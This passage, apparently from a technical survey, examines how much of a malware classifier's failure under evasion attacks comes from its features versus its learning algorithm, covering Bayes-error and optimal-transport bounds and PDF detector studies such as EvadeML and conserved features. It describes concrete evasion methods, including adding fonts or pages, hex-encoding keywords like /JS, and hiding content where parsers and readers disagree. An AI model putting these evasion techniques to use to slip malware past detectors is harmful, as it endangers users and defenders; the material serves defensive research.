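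Jolad, Roman and colleagues (2012), in *A New Family of Bounded Divergence Measures and Application to Signal Detection*, state the general point that a larger distance between two distributions does not guarantee a lower error. They also give a lower bound to go with the upper one. For equally common classes,

½(1 − √(1 − BC²)) ≤ Bayes error ≤ ½ BC.

Applied to the three values from 2020, this gives the following ranges:

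| Malware compared with benign files | BC | Range of the Bayes error |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.05 | 0.06% to 2.5% |
| After the attack on the original classifier | 0.01 | 0.0025% to 0.5% |
| After the attack on the retrained classifier | 0.04 | 0.04% to 2.0% |

The ranges overlap, so the Bayes error could have risen under attack (from 0.1% to 0.4%, for instance) even though BC fell. But all three ranges are low. When half of all files are malicious, an attack that gets every malicious file accepted raises the error to about 50%. If the BC values are roughly right, overlap between the classes explains very little of that error, whether the overlap rose or fell under attack.

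Whether they are roughly right depends on how the researchers estimated them. In 2017 the weak point was the assumption of equal Gaussian clouds. Suppose that half of all benign files have two sound tags and the other half have eight, and that an attacker gives every malicious file exactly five. Both classes then average five tags, so the formula gives a BC of 1, meaning complete overlap. But no benign file has five sound tags, so a rule that rejects that count would catch all the malware. The metric therefore classifies the attack as pure mimicry when it is actually pure blind-spot evasion.

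The result also depends heavily on σ. If an attack reduces the distance between the two averages from 4 units to 3, m is 0.095 with σ = 1 but only 0.005 with σ = 0.5. The true rise in Bayes error with σ = 1 is 0.044. The 2017 values of m therefore reliably show only that the average altered file moved towards the average benign one. An attacker who adds content common in benign files will cause that movement with or without mimicry.

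The 2020 projection carries a different risk. If the researchers fitted it to the same files on which they measured BC, some of the separation may be an artefact. Linear discriminant analysis chooses directions that separate the files it is fitted to, and a test set here contains about 1,750 files, fewer than the number of features. With so few files, the method can often separate two groups even if someone assigned the labels at random. Without this problem, a low BC after projection should be strong evidence that the classes are separable, because reducing thousands of features to two discards information, and this can only leave the true overlap the same or increase it.

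### Retraining as a test

Retraining can provide a measurement without assumptions about the shape of the data. The defender generates attack samples against the existing classifier, trains a new classifier on some of them together with benign files, and tests it on the rest. Apart from sampling error, the new classifier's error on the held-out samples is an upper limit on the Bayes error under that attack.

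Suppose the old classifier is wrong on 45% of a test set that is half benign files and half attack samples, and the new one is wrong on 4%. Then at least 41 of the 45 percentage points of error came from something other than the features. If the new classifier were wrong on 40%, however, that would be only weak evidence that the features were at fault.

The defender has to keep the attack fixed for this purpose. Against a retrained classifier a new attack answers a different question, namely whether the attacker still has somewhere to go. The possible results fall into a few patterns:

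| Held-out samples of the old attack | False alarms | New attack | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| caught | unchanged | fails | retraining closed the blind spots within reach |
| caught | unchanged | succeeds | the attacker found another blind spot or moved to mimicry |
| caught | much higher | either | the old attack samples overlapped with benign files |
| missed | unchanged | succeeds | overlap, a limited learner or too few samples |

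FlashBuster's published results do not show which row applies. The robustness curves for the retrained support vector machines show new attacks made against them and do not report the old attack samples separately. Detection of ordinary files hardly changed in either version, which rules out the third row but leaves the second and fourth. Maiorca and colleagues note that adversarial training might need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of features, so five thousand samples in a space of more than 4,000 dimensions may have been too few.

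Detection of new malware is also a poor measure of whether retraining has made a detector more robust. When the researchers trained on malware from before 2017 and tested on 383 later samples, retraining on attacks raised the RBF machine's accuracy from 75% to 87%, even though it had essentially no effect on the machine's robustness. Real malware writers had evidently not been optimising their files against FlashBuster.

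### Separating attack samples from benign files

Published attempts to repeat the measurement on other detectors are hard to find. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) lists adversarial training, more robust features and add-on attack detectors as separate defences for malware classifiers but does not estimate how much of the error each could remove.

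Attack detectors, though built as defences, come close to providing such an estimate. Training a classifier to tell attack samples from legitimate ones is the simplest form of the retraining test. If the classifier succeeds on held-out samples, those samples were not mimicry, however the original classifier labelled them. Most of the image detectors that Carlini and Wagner defeated had passed this test on earlier attacks, so those attacks had left traces that another decision function could use. That conclusion about the earlier attacks holds even though the detectors later failed.

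Berisha and colleagues offer a method that avoids training a classifier as well as assuming a Gaussian. Applied to this problem, it would pool benign files and attack samples and join them all into a single network with the shortest possible total length, called a minimum spanning tree. If the two groups occupy separate regions, very few links will connect a benign file to an attack sample. If they are thoroughly mixed, many will. With C such links among n samples, the Bayes error lies approximately in the range

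½ − ½√(1 − 2C/n) to C/n.

For 1,000 benign files and 1,000 attack samples with 60 mixed links, the error range is 1.5% to 3%. Comparing this range with the one for unaltered malware would give both a lower and an upper estimate of feature vulnerability, which m does not provide. On the Gaussian data, the upper estimates from 1,000 samples averaged 16.46% when the true error was 10%, and 1.94% when it was 1.90%. Both were closer to the true error than ½BC, even though BC was calculated from the exact parameters.

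These are still estimates, whereas other methods can calculate exact lower limits on error for a stated attack budget. The second average is so close to the true error that some individual runs probably fell below it, and Berisha and colleagues warn that convergence can be arbitrarily slow. Their method also assumes that no two distances between samples are equal. Flash files break this assumption because FlashBuster's features are capped counts, so many files will have identical vectors. A perfect imitation lies at distance zero from the benign file it copies, and when several files share the same vector, the number of mixed links depends on which of them the algorithm joins. Anyone using the method on malware would have to repeat it with ties broken at random and check how much the answer varies.

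## How much error would the best possible learner still make?

The mimicry parameter and the retraining test both assume a single, fixed attack. A defender choosing features also needs to know what an adaptive attacker could do after seeing the finished classifier and choosing the best attack against it. If the best possible learner would still make many errors against such an attacker, only new features can help.

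Let N(x) be the set of feature vectors that the attacker can turn x into, within the budget and the other constraints. It always includes x itself. The least error that any classifier can guarantee is

R* = min over f of the average of [ max over x′ in N(x) of ℓ(y, f(x′)) ].

The defender fixes f first, and the attacker then picks the worst x′ for each sample. Feature vulnerability against an adaptive attacker is R* minus the Bayes error without an attack. Unlike the version for a fixed attack, it is never negative, because the attacker can always leave a sample unchanged. In the earlier three-cell example, it is 0.30 if at most 60% of the malware can reach the legitimate cell, whereas the first fixed attack gave 0.10.

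### Joining samples that the attacker can confuse

With a finite set of samples, finding R* becomes a counting problem. A malicious sample is joined to a legitimate one if the attacker can make its feature vector match the legitimate sample's. For keyword counts under the addition-only constraint, the legitimate file must have at least as many of every keyword, and the total difference must be within the budget. File B and the ordinary document from the two-keyword example are joined once the budget reaches five. File A has no joins at any budget because no legitimate training file has three scripts.

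Every classifier errs on at least one end of each join. If it accepts the shared vector, the malicious sample can evade it, and if it rejects the vector, it raises a false alarm. Its errors therefore form a vertex cover, a set that includes at least one end of every join. Conversely, given any vertex cover, the defender can accept only the vectors of the legitimate samples outside it and reject everything else. This misclassifies only samples in the cover, so the least number of errors is the size of the smallest cover.

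A matching is a set of joins that share no samples. Each of these joins forces a separate error, so the smallest cover is at least as large as the largest matching. With two classes, the sizes are equal by the König–Egerváry theorem, and standard software can find the largest matching efficiently. If each class has n samples and the largest matching has M joins, then R* = M/(2n).

Suppose there are four legitimate samples, b1 to b4, and four malicious ones, m1 to m4, all with different feature vectors. The attacker can give m1, m2 and m3 the same feature vector as b1, but cannot make m4 match any other sample. The joins from m1, m2 and m3 all share b1, so the largest matching contains only one of them.

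| Rule for b1 | False alarms | Successful attacks | Share of all samples misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag it | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1/8 |
| Accept it | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3/8 |

Flagging b1 gives the least error, 1/8. Without an attack, a classifier could get all eight samples right, so the feature vulnerability is also 1/8. But if the defender allows no false positives, the classifier has to accept b1, and three of the four attacks get through. This triples the error attributed to the features to 3/8, although neither the features nor the attacker has changed.

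A defender can also weight false alarms differently from missed attacks. If one false alarm is as bad as w missed attacks, flagging b1 is the better choice as long as w is below 3. The defender then needs the cover with the lowest total weight instead of the smallest cover, and this is still easy to compute for two classes.

If no false alarms are allowed, the calculation is even simpler and only requires counting the malicious samples that can imitate at least one legitimate sample. If m3 could also match b2, the largest matching would contain two joins and R* would rise to 2/8, but the count would still be three of four. Malware detectors can tolerate few false alarms, so this count is often more useful for them than a bound that weighs both kinds of error equally.

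### The same calculation for whole distributions

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, extended the matching argument from finite samples to distributions. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible. Here, moving probability from a point in one class to a point in the other is free if the attacker can make the two coincide, and costs 1 per unit otherwise. If D is the lowest total cost and the classes are equally common, then

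R* = ½(1 − D).

In the example with eight samples, only one quarter of each class can be matched within the attacker's budget, so D = 3/4 and R* = 1/8. Pydi and Jog gave a simpler proof of the formula in *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings*. They also showed that R* equals the ordinary Bayes error when the budget is zero and reaches 1/2, no better than guessing, once the attacker can match the two classes completely.

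In both papers, the attacker can alter samples of either class by up to β, so two samples conflict if they are at most 2β apart. In malware detection, the attacker alters only the malicious sample, so a bound published for a budget of β applies to an attacker who can alter malware by up to 2β.

If the distributions are known, the formula can exactly separate the damage due to the features from the damage due to the learning algorithm. Bhagoji and colleagues solved the case of two Gaussian classes with opposite means and showed that a linear classifier is optimal there. For example, the data might have 17 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. The first averages +1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other, and the remaining sixteen average +0.4 and −0.4. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.4 can cancel the difference between the classes in those sixteen, so the best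 classifier under attack uses only the first feature.

| Classifier | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best without an attack (all 17 features) | 1.4% | 22.6% |
| Best under attack (first feature only) | 6.7% | 13.6% |

The attack raises the first classifier's error by 21.2 percentage points. Of these, 12.2 come from the features, since no classifier can get below 13.6% error under attack, and the other 9.0 come from the choice of decision function. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* warns against confusing the two errors in the last column. The robust classifier makes almost five times as many errors as the first without an attack, so a defender who expects few attacks may prefer the first.

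### How far image classifiers are from the limit

Bhagoji and colleagues computed the bound for small images of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and photographed objects and animals (CIFAR-10). From each dataset they took 2,000 training images of class 3 and 2,000 of class 7, measured the distance between every pair of images from different classes, linked the pairs within 2β of each other, and found the largest matching. They then compared the bound with the error of neural networks they had trained adversarially.

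The attacker's budget is the ℓ₂ distance, the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixels. The networks' error was higher than the minimum set by the bound, and the gap grew with the budget. Adversarial training stopped converging at a budget of about 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Yet the CIFAR-10 classes were the best separated, since an attacker needed a much larger budget there to reduce every classifier to guessing. Training therefore failed at the smallest budget on the dataset where the bound allowed the most robustness, which suggests that the learning algorithm was the source of the failure.

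When the budget instead limited the change to each pixel separately (the ℓ∞ distance), the bound was almost always zero until the limit reached half the pixel range. At that point the attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the separation directly in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. For each image, they found the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest of these distances in each data set, with pixel values from 0 to 1. SVHN consists of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is a subset of a large collection of photographs.

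| Data set | Usual attack budget per pixel | Separation needed (twice the budget) | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from test to training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

These figures leave out a few duplicated or very noisy images in the last two sets. Since every distance exceeds twice the budget, the training data has no joins and the bound is zero. Yang and colleagues also proved that when classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class is perfectly accurate, even after changes of up to r. This works because a changed image is still within r of its own class and at least r from every other.

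They concluded that current training methods, rather than the data, force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The three most robust methods they tested did much worse on test images than on training images. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, narrowed this gap.

### More than two classes

Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, extended the bound to any number of classes. Pairs are no longer enough, because the attacker may be able to turn three or more samples into the same image. Let p_v be the probability of sample v, and q_v the probability that the classifier labels it correctly under attack. The least error comes from a linear program:

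maximise Σ p_v q_v, with every q_v ≥ 0 and Σ q_v ≤ 1 over each group of samples from different classes that the attacker can make identical.

The least error is 1 minus this maximum. A classifier that gives a definite label can reach it when there are two classes, but with three, a classifier that answers at random may do better. Suppose that the attacker can make any two of three equally common images, one from each class, look the same, but not all three. A definite classifier gets only one of them right, an error of 2/3, while one that chooses evenly between the two possible classes gets each right half the time, an error of 1/2. Finding the best definite classifier is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an efficient method for all cases.

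Larger groups make the calculation slow. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4, it took about three minutes with pairs only and almost three hours with triples, and it did not finish in a day with groups of four. But the triples hardly changed the result at the budgets used in practice. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) considers other ways of scoring errors and proposes a bound that takes less computation.

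Dai and colleagues compared their bounds with the best certified classifiers they found on a leaderboard. Certified classifiers come with a proof that no change within the budget can alter a given label. The figures date from 2023.

| Data set | ℓ₂ budget | Error of the best certified classifier | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 27% | about 0 |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 44% | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 60% | about 0 |
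| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 80% | about 0 |

Certification exaggerates the gap somewhat, because it counts an image as an error whenever the proof fails, even if no attack on it exists. But Dai and colleagues found a similar gap without certificates. They trained networks adversarially on three CIFAR-10 classes and attacked them on the same training images. At a budget where the bound was near zero, the error stayed around 60%, close to the 67% expected from random guessing. Larger networks helped only at the smallest budget tested. Removing the images that even the optimal classifier gets wrong raised the error at a budget of 3 from 57% to 64%.

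In *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021), Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues found a gap at larger budgets for two classes as well, using a loss that also accounts for the classifier's confidence.

### Bounds for features that are already fixed

All these bounds treat the pixels as the features. A security team more often has a fixed feature extractor and wants to know how well any classifier could do on its output. In *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023) address this by changing the condition for joining two inputs. Inputs u and v conflict if the attacker can alter them so that the feature extractor f gives both the same output, even if the altered inputs still differ.

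One of their examples uses a ReLU, a common neural network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Let u = (1, 4) and v = (9, −5). Without the ReLU, the attacker has to move both points to their midpoint to make them identical, a distance of 6.02 each. With it, the attacker can move u to (4, 0) and v to (4, −5), a distance of only 5 each, because the ReLU turns both into (4, 0). The moves are shorter because the feature extractor, here the ReLU, removes the remaining difference between the points.

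For a linear extractor, an exact formula gives the smallest budget that creates a conflict. For deeper networks, Bhagoji and colleagues search for conflicts step by step. The search may miss some conflicts, but that can only make the error estimate smaller, so it is still a valid lower bound.

They applied the method layer by layer to small networks trained on two classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. In fully connected networks, the first layer raised the lowest achievable loss above its level for raw pixels, and the ReLU after it raised the loss considerably more. Making the layers two or four times narrower raised it further. A convolutional first layer did not raise the loss, because it output more values than it took in. Adversarial training made the features more robust, though with diminishing benefit as the training budget grew.

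In these networks, therefore, part of the vulnerability that a classifier on the last layer would inherit came from the network's layers rather than from the pixels. A team that can retrain only the final classifier would have to count that part as feature vulnerability. The method has not been extended to large modern networks, partly because it cannot handle attention, the central mechanism in most language models.

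### What a finite sample misses

A bound of zero computed from a few thousand samples may be far below the true R*. For example, suppose there is no attack and both classes follow the same continuous distribution, so the true Bayes error is 50%. Two samples will almost never be identical, so there are no joins and the computed bound is zero. The corresponding classifier accepts only the exact vectors of the legitimate samples it was given, so it is useless for new files.

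The computed minimum tends to be too low because a classifier fitted to one sample does at least as well on that sample as the truly best classifier does. Averaged over many samples, the computed minimum therefore cannot exceed the true R*. In Dai and colleagues' results for the digits 1, 4 and 7, the bound rises as they add data. The full training set has about 6,000 images per class.

| ℓ₂ budget | Bound from 1,000 images per class | Bound from the full training set |
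|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.20% | 0.45% |
| 2.5 | 1.93% | 2.60% |
| 3.0 | 8.77% | 10.98% |
| 3.5 | 22.83% | 25.87% |

The true values are probably even higher. The relative change is largest at the smallest budget, where the bound depends on a few unusually close pairs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their distances describe samples, not the underlying distribution, but they argue that close pairs must be rare because test images were also far from training images of other classes.

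Calculating a margin of error for the bound is also difficult. A pair counts fully if it is just inside the budget and not at all if it is just outside, so a slight change in the data can add or remove a join. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) studies how sample estimates vary around the true value, and finds that this all-or-nothing cost function lacks the regularity that such an analysis needs.

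The objection limits what can be concluded about new images from a zero bound, since the classifier that achieves it may not generalise. It does not affect comparisons on the training data. If a network misclassifies 60% of its own training images under attack, and a classifier exists that makes almost no errors on them, the shortfall comes from the learner.

Some theorists have argued that the true R* must be high for images, because in spaces with many dimensions almost every point lies close to a class boundary. This argument assumes that each class is spread fairly evenly over the space. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* by estimating the volume that image classes occupy in three data sets. They found that the volume shrank at least exponentially as the resolution rose. With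 the measured volumes, one well-known formula for the minimum probability of a successful attack gave a value below zero, so it set no effective minimum.

The volumes are rough estimates, since the researchers calculated them by creating many altered copies of each image. Small volumes don't guarantee a robust classifier, because the classes might still lie close together. In the same study, attacks on trained networks needed a smaller average change per pixel as resolution rose. For one network that classified seed photographs, the mean squared change fell tenfold between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels. But the larger image has 39 times as many pixels, so the total squared change grew about fourfold. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the data or the networks cause the trend.

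### When a robust classifier exists but is hard to learn

R* does not include the extra error that comes from learning from a limited number of examples, and a real learner may need many more examples to withstand an attack than to classify ordinary samples. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal derived the lowest error that any learning rule can reach from n examples when the classes are Gaussian and their means are unknown.

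To see the size of the effect, take 10,000 independent features with a standard deviation of 1 and class means about 20 apart. The attacker can move each sample by an ℓ₂ distance of 5. Their result then gives approximately these errors for the best possible learner:

| Training examples | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13% | 50% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 2% |
| Unlimited | almost 0 | less than 0.0001% |

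Ten examples are enough to classify ordinary samples but useless under attack. In all three rows, a learner with enough data would make almost no errors, so the features are almost perfectly sound, though a defender who saw only the first row could easily blame them.

Even with enough data, learning a robust classifier may take too much computation. As Bhagoji and colleagues note, *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* proved that for some tasks, no efficient algorithm that uses the data only through statistical averages can learn a robust classifier. The resulting errors still count as learning vulnerability, but if nobody can find the better decision function in a reasonable time, changing the features may be the only practical fix.

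## Which features can an attacker not imitate?

New features help only if attackers cannot copy them, and that depends on which working malicious files they can build. A malicious file z can imitate a legitimate file b if an attacker can turn z into a file z′ that still does its damage when opened and has the same feature vector as b, written φ(z′) = φ(b).

Under the addition-only constraint, the earlier condition for joining two samples carries over. Leaving the budget aside, the attacker needs a legitimate file with

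φ(b) ≥ φ(z) in every feature.

In the two-keyword example, file B meets this condition but file A does not. No single feature in FlashBuster ruled out imitation, but a combination of common features can.

*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) studied Android malware detectors that record which permissions, function calls, web addresses and similar strings an app contains. Some of its figures can be read as the share of malicious apps whose features all occur together in some benign app. That share is 32% when the detector uses 10,000 selected features, 14% with 100,000, and 3% with every string in the app. On this reading, longer feature lists leave less malware that an attacker could make look benign just by adding features. But many of the extra strings are addresses and component names, which an attacker may be able to change, so the 3% holds only for an attacker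 who removes nothing.

### From a feature vector to a working file

The condition above is necessary but not sufficient, because there may be no file with the required numbers. Šrndić and Laskov ran into this problem in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), when they attacked PDFrate, a public online detector of malicious PDF files. PDFrate is a random forest of 1,000 trees that uses 202 features, such as file size, the length of the author's name and the number of fonts. Its score is the share of trees that vote "malicious". Šrndić and Laskov could compute 135 of the features, and their tool could set 35 of these freely and raise another 33.

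They first ran each attack on feature vectors, and then built a file that came as close as possible to the result. For one malicious file, the 2013 gradient attack with its density term produced these values:

| Feature | Original file | Vector chosen by the attack | File actually built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size in bytes | 2,726 | −426,760 | 26,782 |
| Characters in author's name | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| End-of-object markers | 11 | 918 | 465 |
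| /JavaScript keywords | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Fonts | 0 | 86 | 86 |

The feature values chosen by the attack included a negative file size, which is impossible, and an author's name of length zero that contained two lower-case letters, one capital, three digits and five other characters. The built file has all eleven characters, so its author's name does not have the specified length of zero. A density term based on real documents did not prevent such contradictions, because it only pulls the search towards legitimate files and does not enforce the rules that relate their features.

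The built files still often evaded PDFrate. Šrndić and Laskov attacked 100 malicious files, nearly all of which had scored 100%. The median score fell to between 28% and 42%, depending on the attack and on what the attacker knew. At a threshold of 50%, at least three quarters of the files evaded detection in all but one version of the attack. Knowing the features helped the attacker most. An attacker who knew only the features could lower the median to about 33%, and also knowing the training data and the type of classifier lowered it only to 28%.

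In one attack on PDFrate, which Šrndić and Laskov call mimicry, the tool copied the adjustable features of 30 benign files in turn and kept the best result. The tool could not directly control two thirds of PDFrate's features, so the altered files were probably still distinguishable from the benign ones. Their retraining test supports this, because a local copy of the detector caught the attack again after they added examples of it to the training data. Training on a different attack left accuracy on the mimicry files below 10%.

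Šrndić and Laskov blame the design of the features for PDFrate's weakness, but the successful retraining suggests that much of the weakness came from the decision function, at least for the attacks they ran. It doesn't show how well the retrained detector would have worked against an attacker who adapted to it.

Tests that change only feature vectors, not actual files, can exaggerate a threat. PDFrate's designers had simulated an attacker who gives the most important features random values typical of benign files. Šrndić and Laskov repeated this simulation on the ten most important features, and accuracy dropped sharply. The attack was ineffective on real files because their tool could adjust only five of the ten features, and each change disturbed others.

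### Building evasive files by trial and error

Vector tests can also underestimate attackers, by ruling out changes that are possible in practice. Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, avoided vectors altogether. Their system, EvadeML, alters the PDF file itself and needs only the detector's score. It works in generations:

1. Make 48 variants of a malicious file by randomly deleting, inserting or replacing objects. The new objects come from three benign files.
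2. Open each variant in a sandbox and check that it still contacts the same internet addresses as the original.
3. Discard the variants that no longer work, and score the rest with the detector.
4. Alter the most promising variants again, for up to 20 generations.

EvadeML also reuses sequences of changes that worked on earlier files. Xu and colleagues ran it on 500 malicious files against a reimplementation of PDFrate and against Hidost, a support vector machine with an RBF kernel. Hidost records whether each of 6,087 structural paths, such as /Root/Pages, occurs in the file. EvadeML found a working evasive variant of every file for both detectors. This took an average of 16 minutes per file for PDFrate and 5 minutes for Hidost on one desktop computer.

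Inserting a single page object was enough to get 155 of the 500 files past PDFrate. In one example, new pages added 70 fonts and helped lower the score from 0.998 to 0.43. Most malware in the training data had no fonts because its writers had not bothered to include any text. PDFrate had learned from this habit, which an attacker can easily change.

The addition-only constraint was also too strict for PDF files. Of the 2,859 variants that evaded Hidost, 761 only added features, 21 only removed them and 2,077 did both. The /JavaScript keyword was removable even from malware that relies on a script, because the targeted version of Adobe Reader ran the script without it. Only a test on a working file can show whether a feature is indispensable.

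Xu and colleagues conclude that the detectors fail because they rely on superficial features, and doubt that any of those features are robust. Later work complicates both their result and their diagnosis. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017), Tong, Li and colleagues found a bug in EvadeML that produced the wrong feature vectors. With the bug fixed, the version of Hidost that Xu and colleagues attacked caught 16% of the attacks instead of none. Tong and colleagues then retrained it on EvadeML's output, using the same 6,087 features. The retrained version resisted 96% of new EvadeML attacks, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary files.

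Using a different decision function on the same features therefore removed most of the damage. The features were easy to change, as Xu and colleagues had found, but the changed files still did not look like legitimate ones.

### Starting from a legitimate file

In reverse mimicry, the attacker starts with a legitimate document and hides a malicious payload in it, disturbing its structure as little as possible. The payload can be a script, an executable program or a second PDF file. The attacker needs no knowledge of the detector, because the document already has the pages, fonts and metadata of a legitimate one.

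When an attacker adds a payload to a benign document b, the new file's feature vector is φ(b) plus whatever the payload adds. If the features do not register the payload, the imitation is perfect. If they do, the file differs from b in only a few features, and detection depends on how heavily the detector weights them. A detector that lets benign features offset suspicious ones will often accept the file.

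Embedding a payload in an existing document may break the payload. Tong and colleagues ran 500 files made this way, each with an injected script, in a sandbox, which detected malicious behaviour in 376. Xu and colleagues add that because the embedding is done by hand, it works only with simple payloads. Some malware, described in a survey by Maiorca and colleagues, spreads its script over several objects. Such malware would be harder to fit into an existing document without leaving structural traces.

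Attackers can also exploit differences between the detector's parser and the PDF reader. Šrndić and Laskov placed their added content between the file's table of objects and its end section, where PDFrate counted it but PDF readers skipped it.

An attacker can also use the same mismatch to hide content. The PDF format allows any character in a keyword to be written as a number, so /JS can become /#4a#53. A PDF reader treats the two as identical, but a detector that searches for the literal text misses the scripts, even though they are still in the file. Tong and colleagues disguised seven keywords in this way.

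Such files can satisfy φ(z′) = φ(b) even when malware and legitimate documents differ in the property the feature was meant to measure. The remedy is a parser that decodes names, unpacks compressed objects and follows the same references as the reader. Until the parser does this, attackers may be able to hide a feature that seems indispensable.

### Features that the malware needs

Instead of guessing which features are indispensable, Tong and colleagues tested for them. They call a feature conserved if an attacker cannot change it on its own without breaking the malware. Their search works on features that record only presence or absence:

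- They delete the objects of a malicious PDF one at a time and run each resulting file in a sandbox. If the file still behaves maliciously, the corresponding feature is not conserved.
- If the behaviour disappears, they go back to the intact file and replace the object with one from a benign document. The feature remains a candidate only if this also breaks the malware.
- They combine the results from many files, and drop a feature if at least three times as many files can do without it as need it. Features that depend on a dropped one go too.

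Only 8 of the 6,087 features in the older version of Hidost were conserved, along with 7 of 961 in a newer version and 4 of 135 in PDFrate. They include /OpenAction/JS, the path to a script that runs when the document opens, and /Pages, which ordinary documents also have. A conserved feature therefore limits what the attacker can change, but it is not necessarily a sign of malware.

Ordinary statistical selection misses most of these features. When Tong and colleagues used a standard method to pick the eight most useful features for the older Hidost, only three were conserved, and the resulting classifier was easy to evade. The method had to keep 510 features before it included all eight conserved ones. It selects features that separate the classes in existing data, including some that reflect habit, such as missing fonts, whereas whether a feature is conserved depends on what the malware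 needs to run.

A classifier that used only the eight conserved features resisted EvadeML on all 100 test files, but it was too inaccurate for practical use. At a false positive rate of 4%, it missed 11% of unaltered malware. About 4% of the benign files also contained JavaScript, so the presence of a script was not enough to show that a file was malicious.

Tong and colleagues got better results by keeping all the features and using adversarial training in which the simulated attacker could change any feature except the conserved ones. The table shows the share of 100 malicious files for which EvadeML then failed to find an evasive variant.

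| Detector | Original | Retrained on EvadeML | Retrained on unrestricted feature changes | Retrained with conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidost, older version | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost, newer version | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFrate, numerical features | 2% | 96% | 100% | not applicable |
| PDFrate, presence or absence only | 100% | not needed | 100% | 100% |

If the simulated attacker is allowed to change every feature, it can remove the script that makes a file malicious. The classifier then has to label harmless feature vectors as malware, which distorts its decision boundary. Holding the conserved features constant prevents this, and it also reduced the loss of accuracy on ordinary files.

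The last two rows use the same 135 properties of a file. PDFrate became fully resistant to EvadeML, without any retraining, when it recorded only whether each property was zero. One likely reason is that adding fonts to a file that already had one no longer helped the attacker. Discarding information can therefore make a representation safer if that information is mainly useful to attackers.

Some of this protection failed against the other attacks. In most cases, MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose features to add, evaded the detectors retrained on EvadeML every time, but it never evaded those trained with conserved features fixed. When disguised keywords hid the conserved features, a classifier that used only those features caught nothing. PDFrate retrained with those features fixed still caught 98%, because it had also learned to use the rest of the file.

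Reverse mimicry was harder to stop. The injected scripts sat on structural paths too rare for Hidost to include among its features, so the features missed part of the payload. Tong and colleagues suggest that detectors based on file structure may be inherently difficult to protect. Reverse mimicry is a clearer case of feature vulnerability than EvadeML, since a better decision function cannot recover the missing information.

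The list of conserved features also depends on the malware used to find it, because a feature that one exploit needs may be irrelevant to another. Tong and colleagues took their attack samples from EvadeML's collection of 500 files, all of which exploit one of two flaws in how Adobe Reader handles JavaScript. The survey by Maiorca and colleagues lists other flaws that attackers have exploited through embedded images, fonts and Flash files. In the tests by Tong and colleagues, 14% of the malware did not use JavaScript.

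### Choosing features with the attacker in mind

Adversarial feature selection, proposed by Zhang and colleagues in the paper that also introduced the two-sided search, does not look for indispensable features. It chooses the set of features θ that maximises

G(θ) + λS(θ),

where G is the classifier's estimated accuracy, S is the average number of changes an attacker needs to evade it, and λ sets how much this effort counts. The algorithm adds or removes one feature at a time, trains a classifier and simulates attacks on it to estimate S.

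This reveals a risk of ordinary feature selection, which may keep a handful of very informative features that an attacker can change in a few steps. But a high S only means that evasion takes many changes. If each change is easy and safe to automate, as inserting pages into a PDF is, the number of changes may not deter the attacker.

In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) used a stricter rule for Windows programs. They compared 1,033 altered programs with the originals and kept only the features that the attacks had never lowered. They also drew up by hand a separate list of 40 features that are difficult to reduce without the source code, including the number of sections in a program and the number of functions it imports.

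Each combination of features and classifier was tested with eight automated attacks on 200 detected malicious programs. The AUC in the table is the probability that a malicious program scores higher than a benign one, so 50% is no better than chance. Boosted trees classify a program by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees.

| Features | Ordinary boosted trees: AUC | Attacks resisted | Monotone boosted trees: AUC | Attacks resisted |
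|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER, a standard set | 97.5% | 75.0% | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| EMBER features that no attack had lowered | 93.8% | 100% | 86.7% | 100% |
| 40 chosen by hand | 92.3% | 99.0% | 76.2% | 100% |

Feature selection raised the ordinary classifier's robustness by 25 percentage points and lowered its AUC by less than 4 points, so the features mattered a great deal in this test. The attacks used only the detector's output and were limited to 60 seconds each, so a stronger attacker might still evade the ordinary trees that scored 100%. The monotone trees in the right-hand columns come with a guarantee, under conditions explained below.

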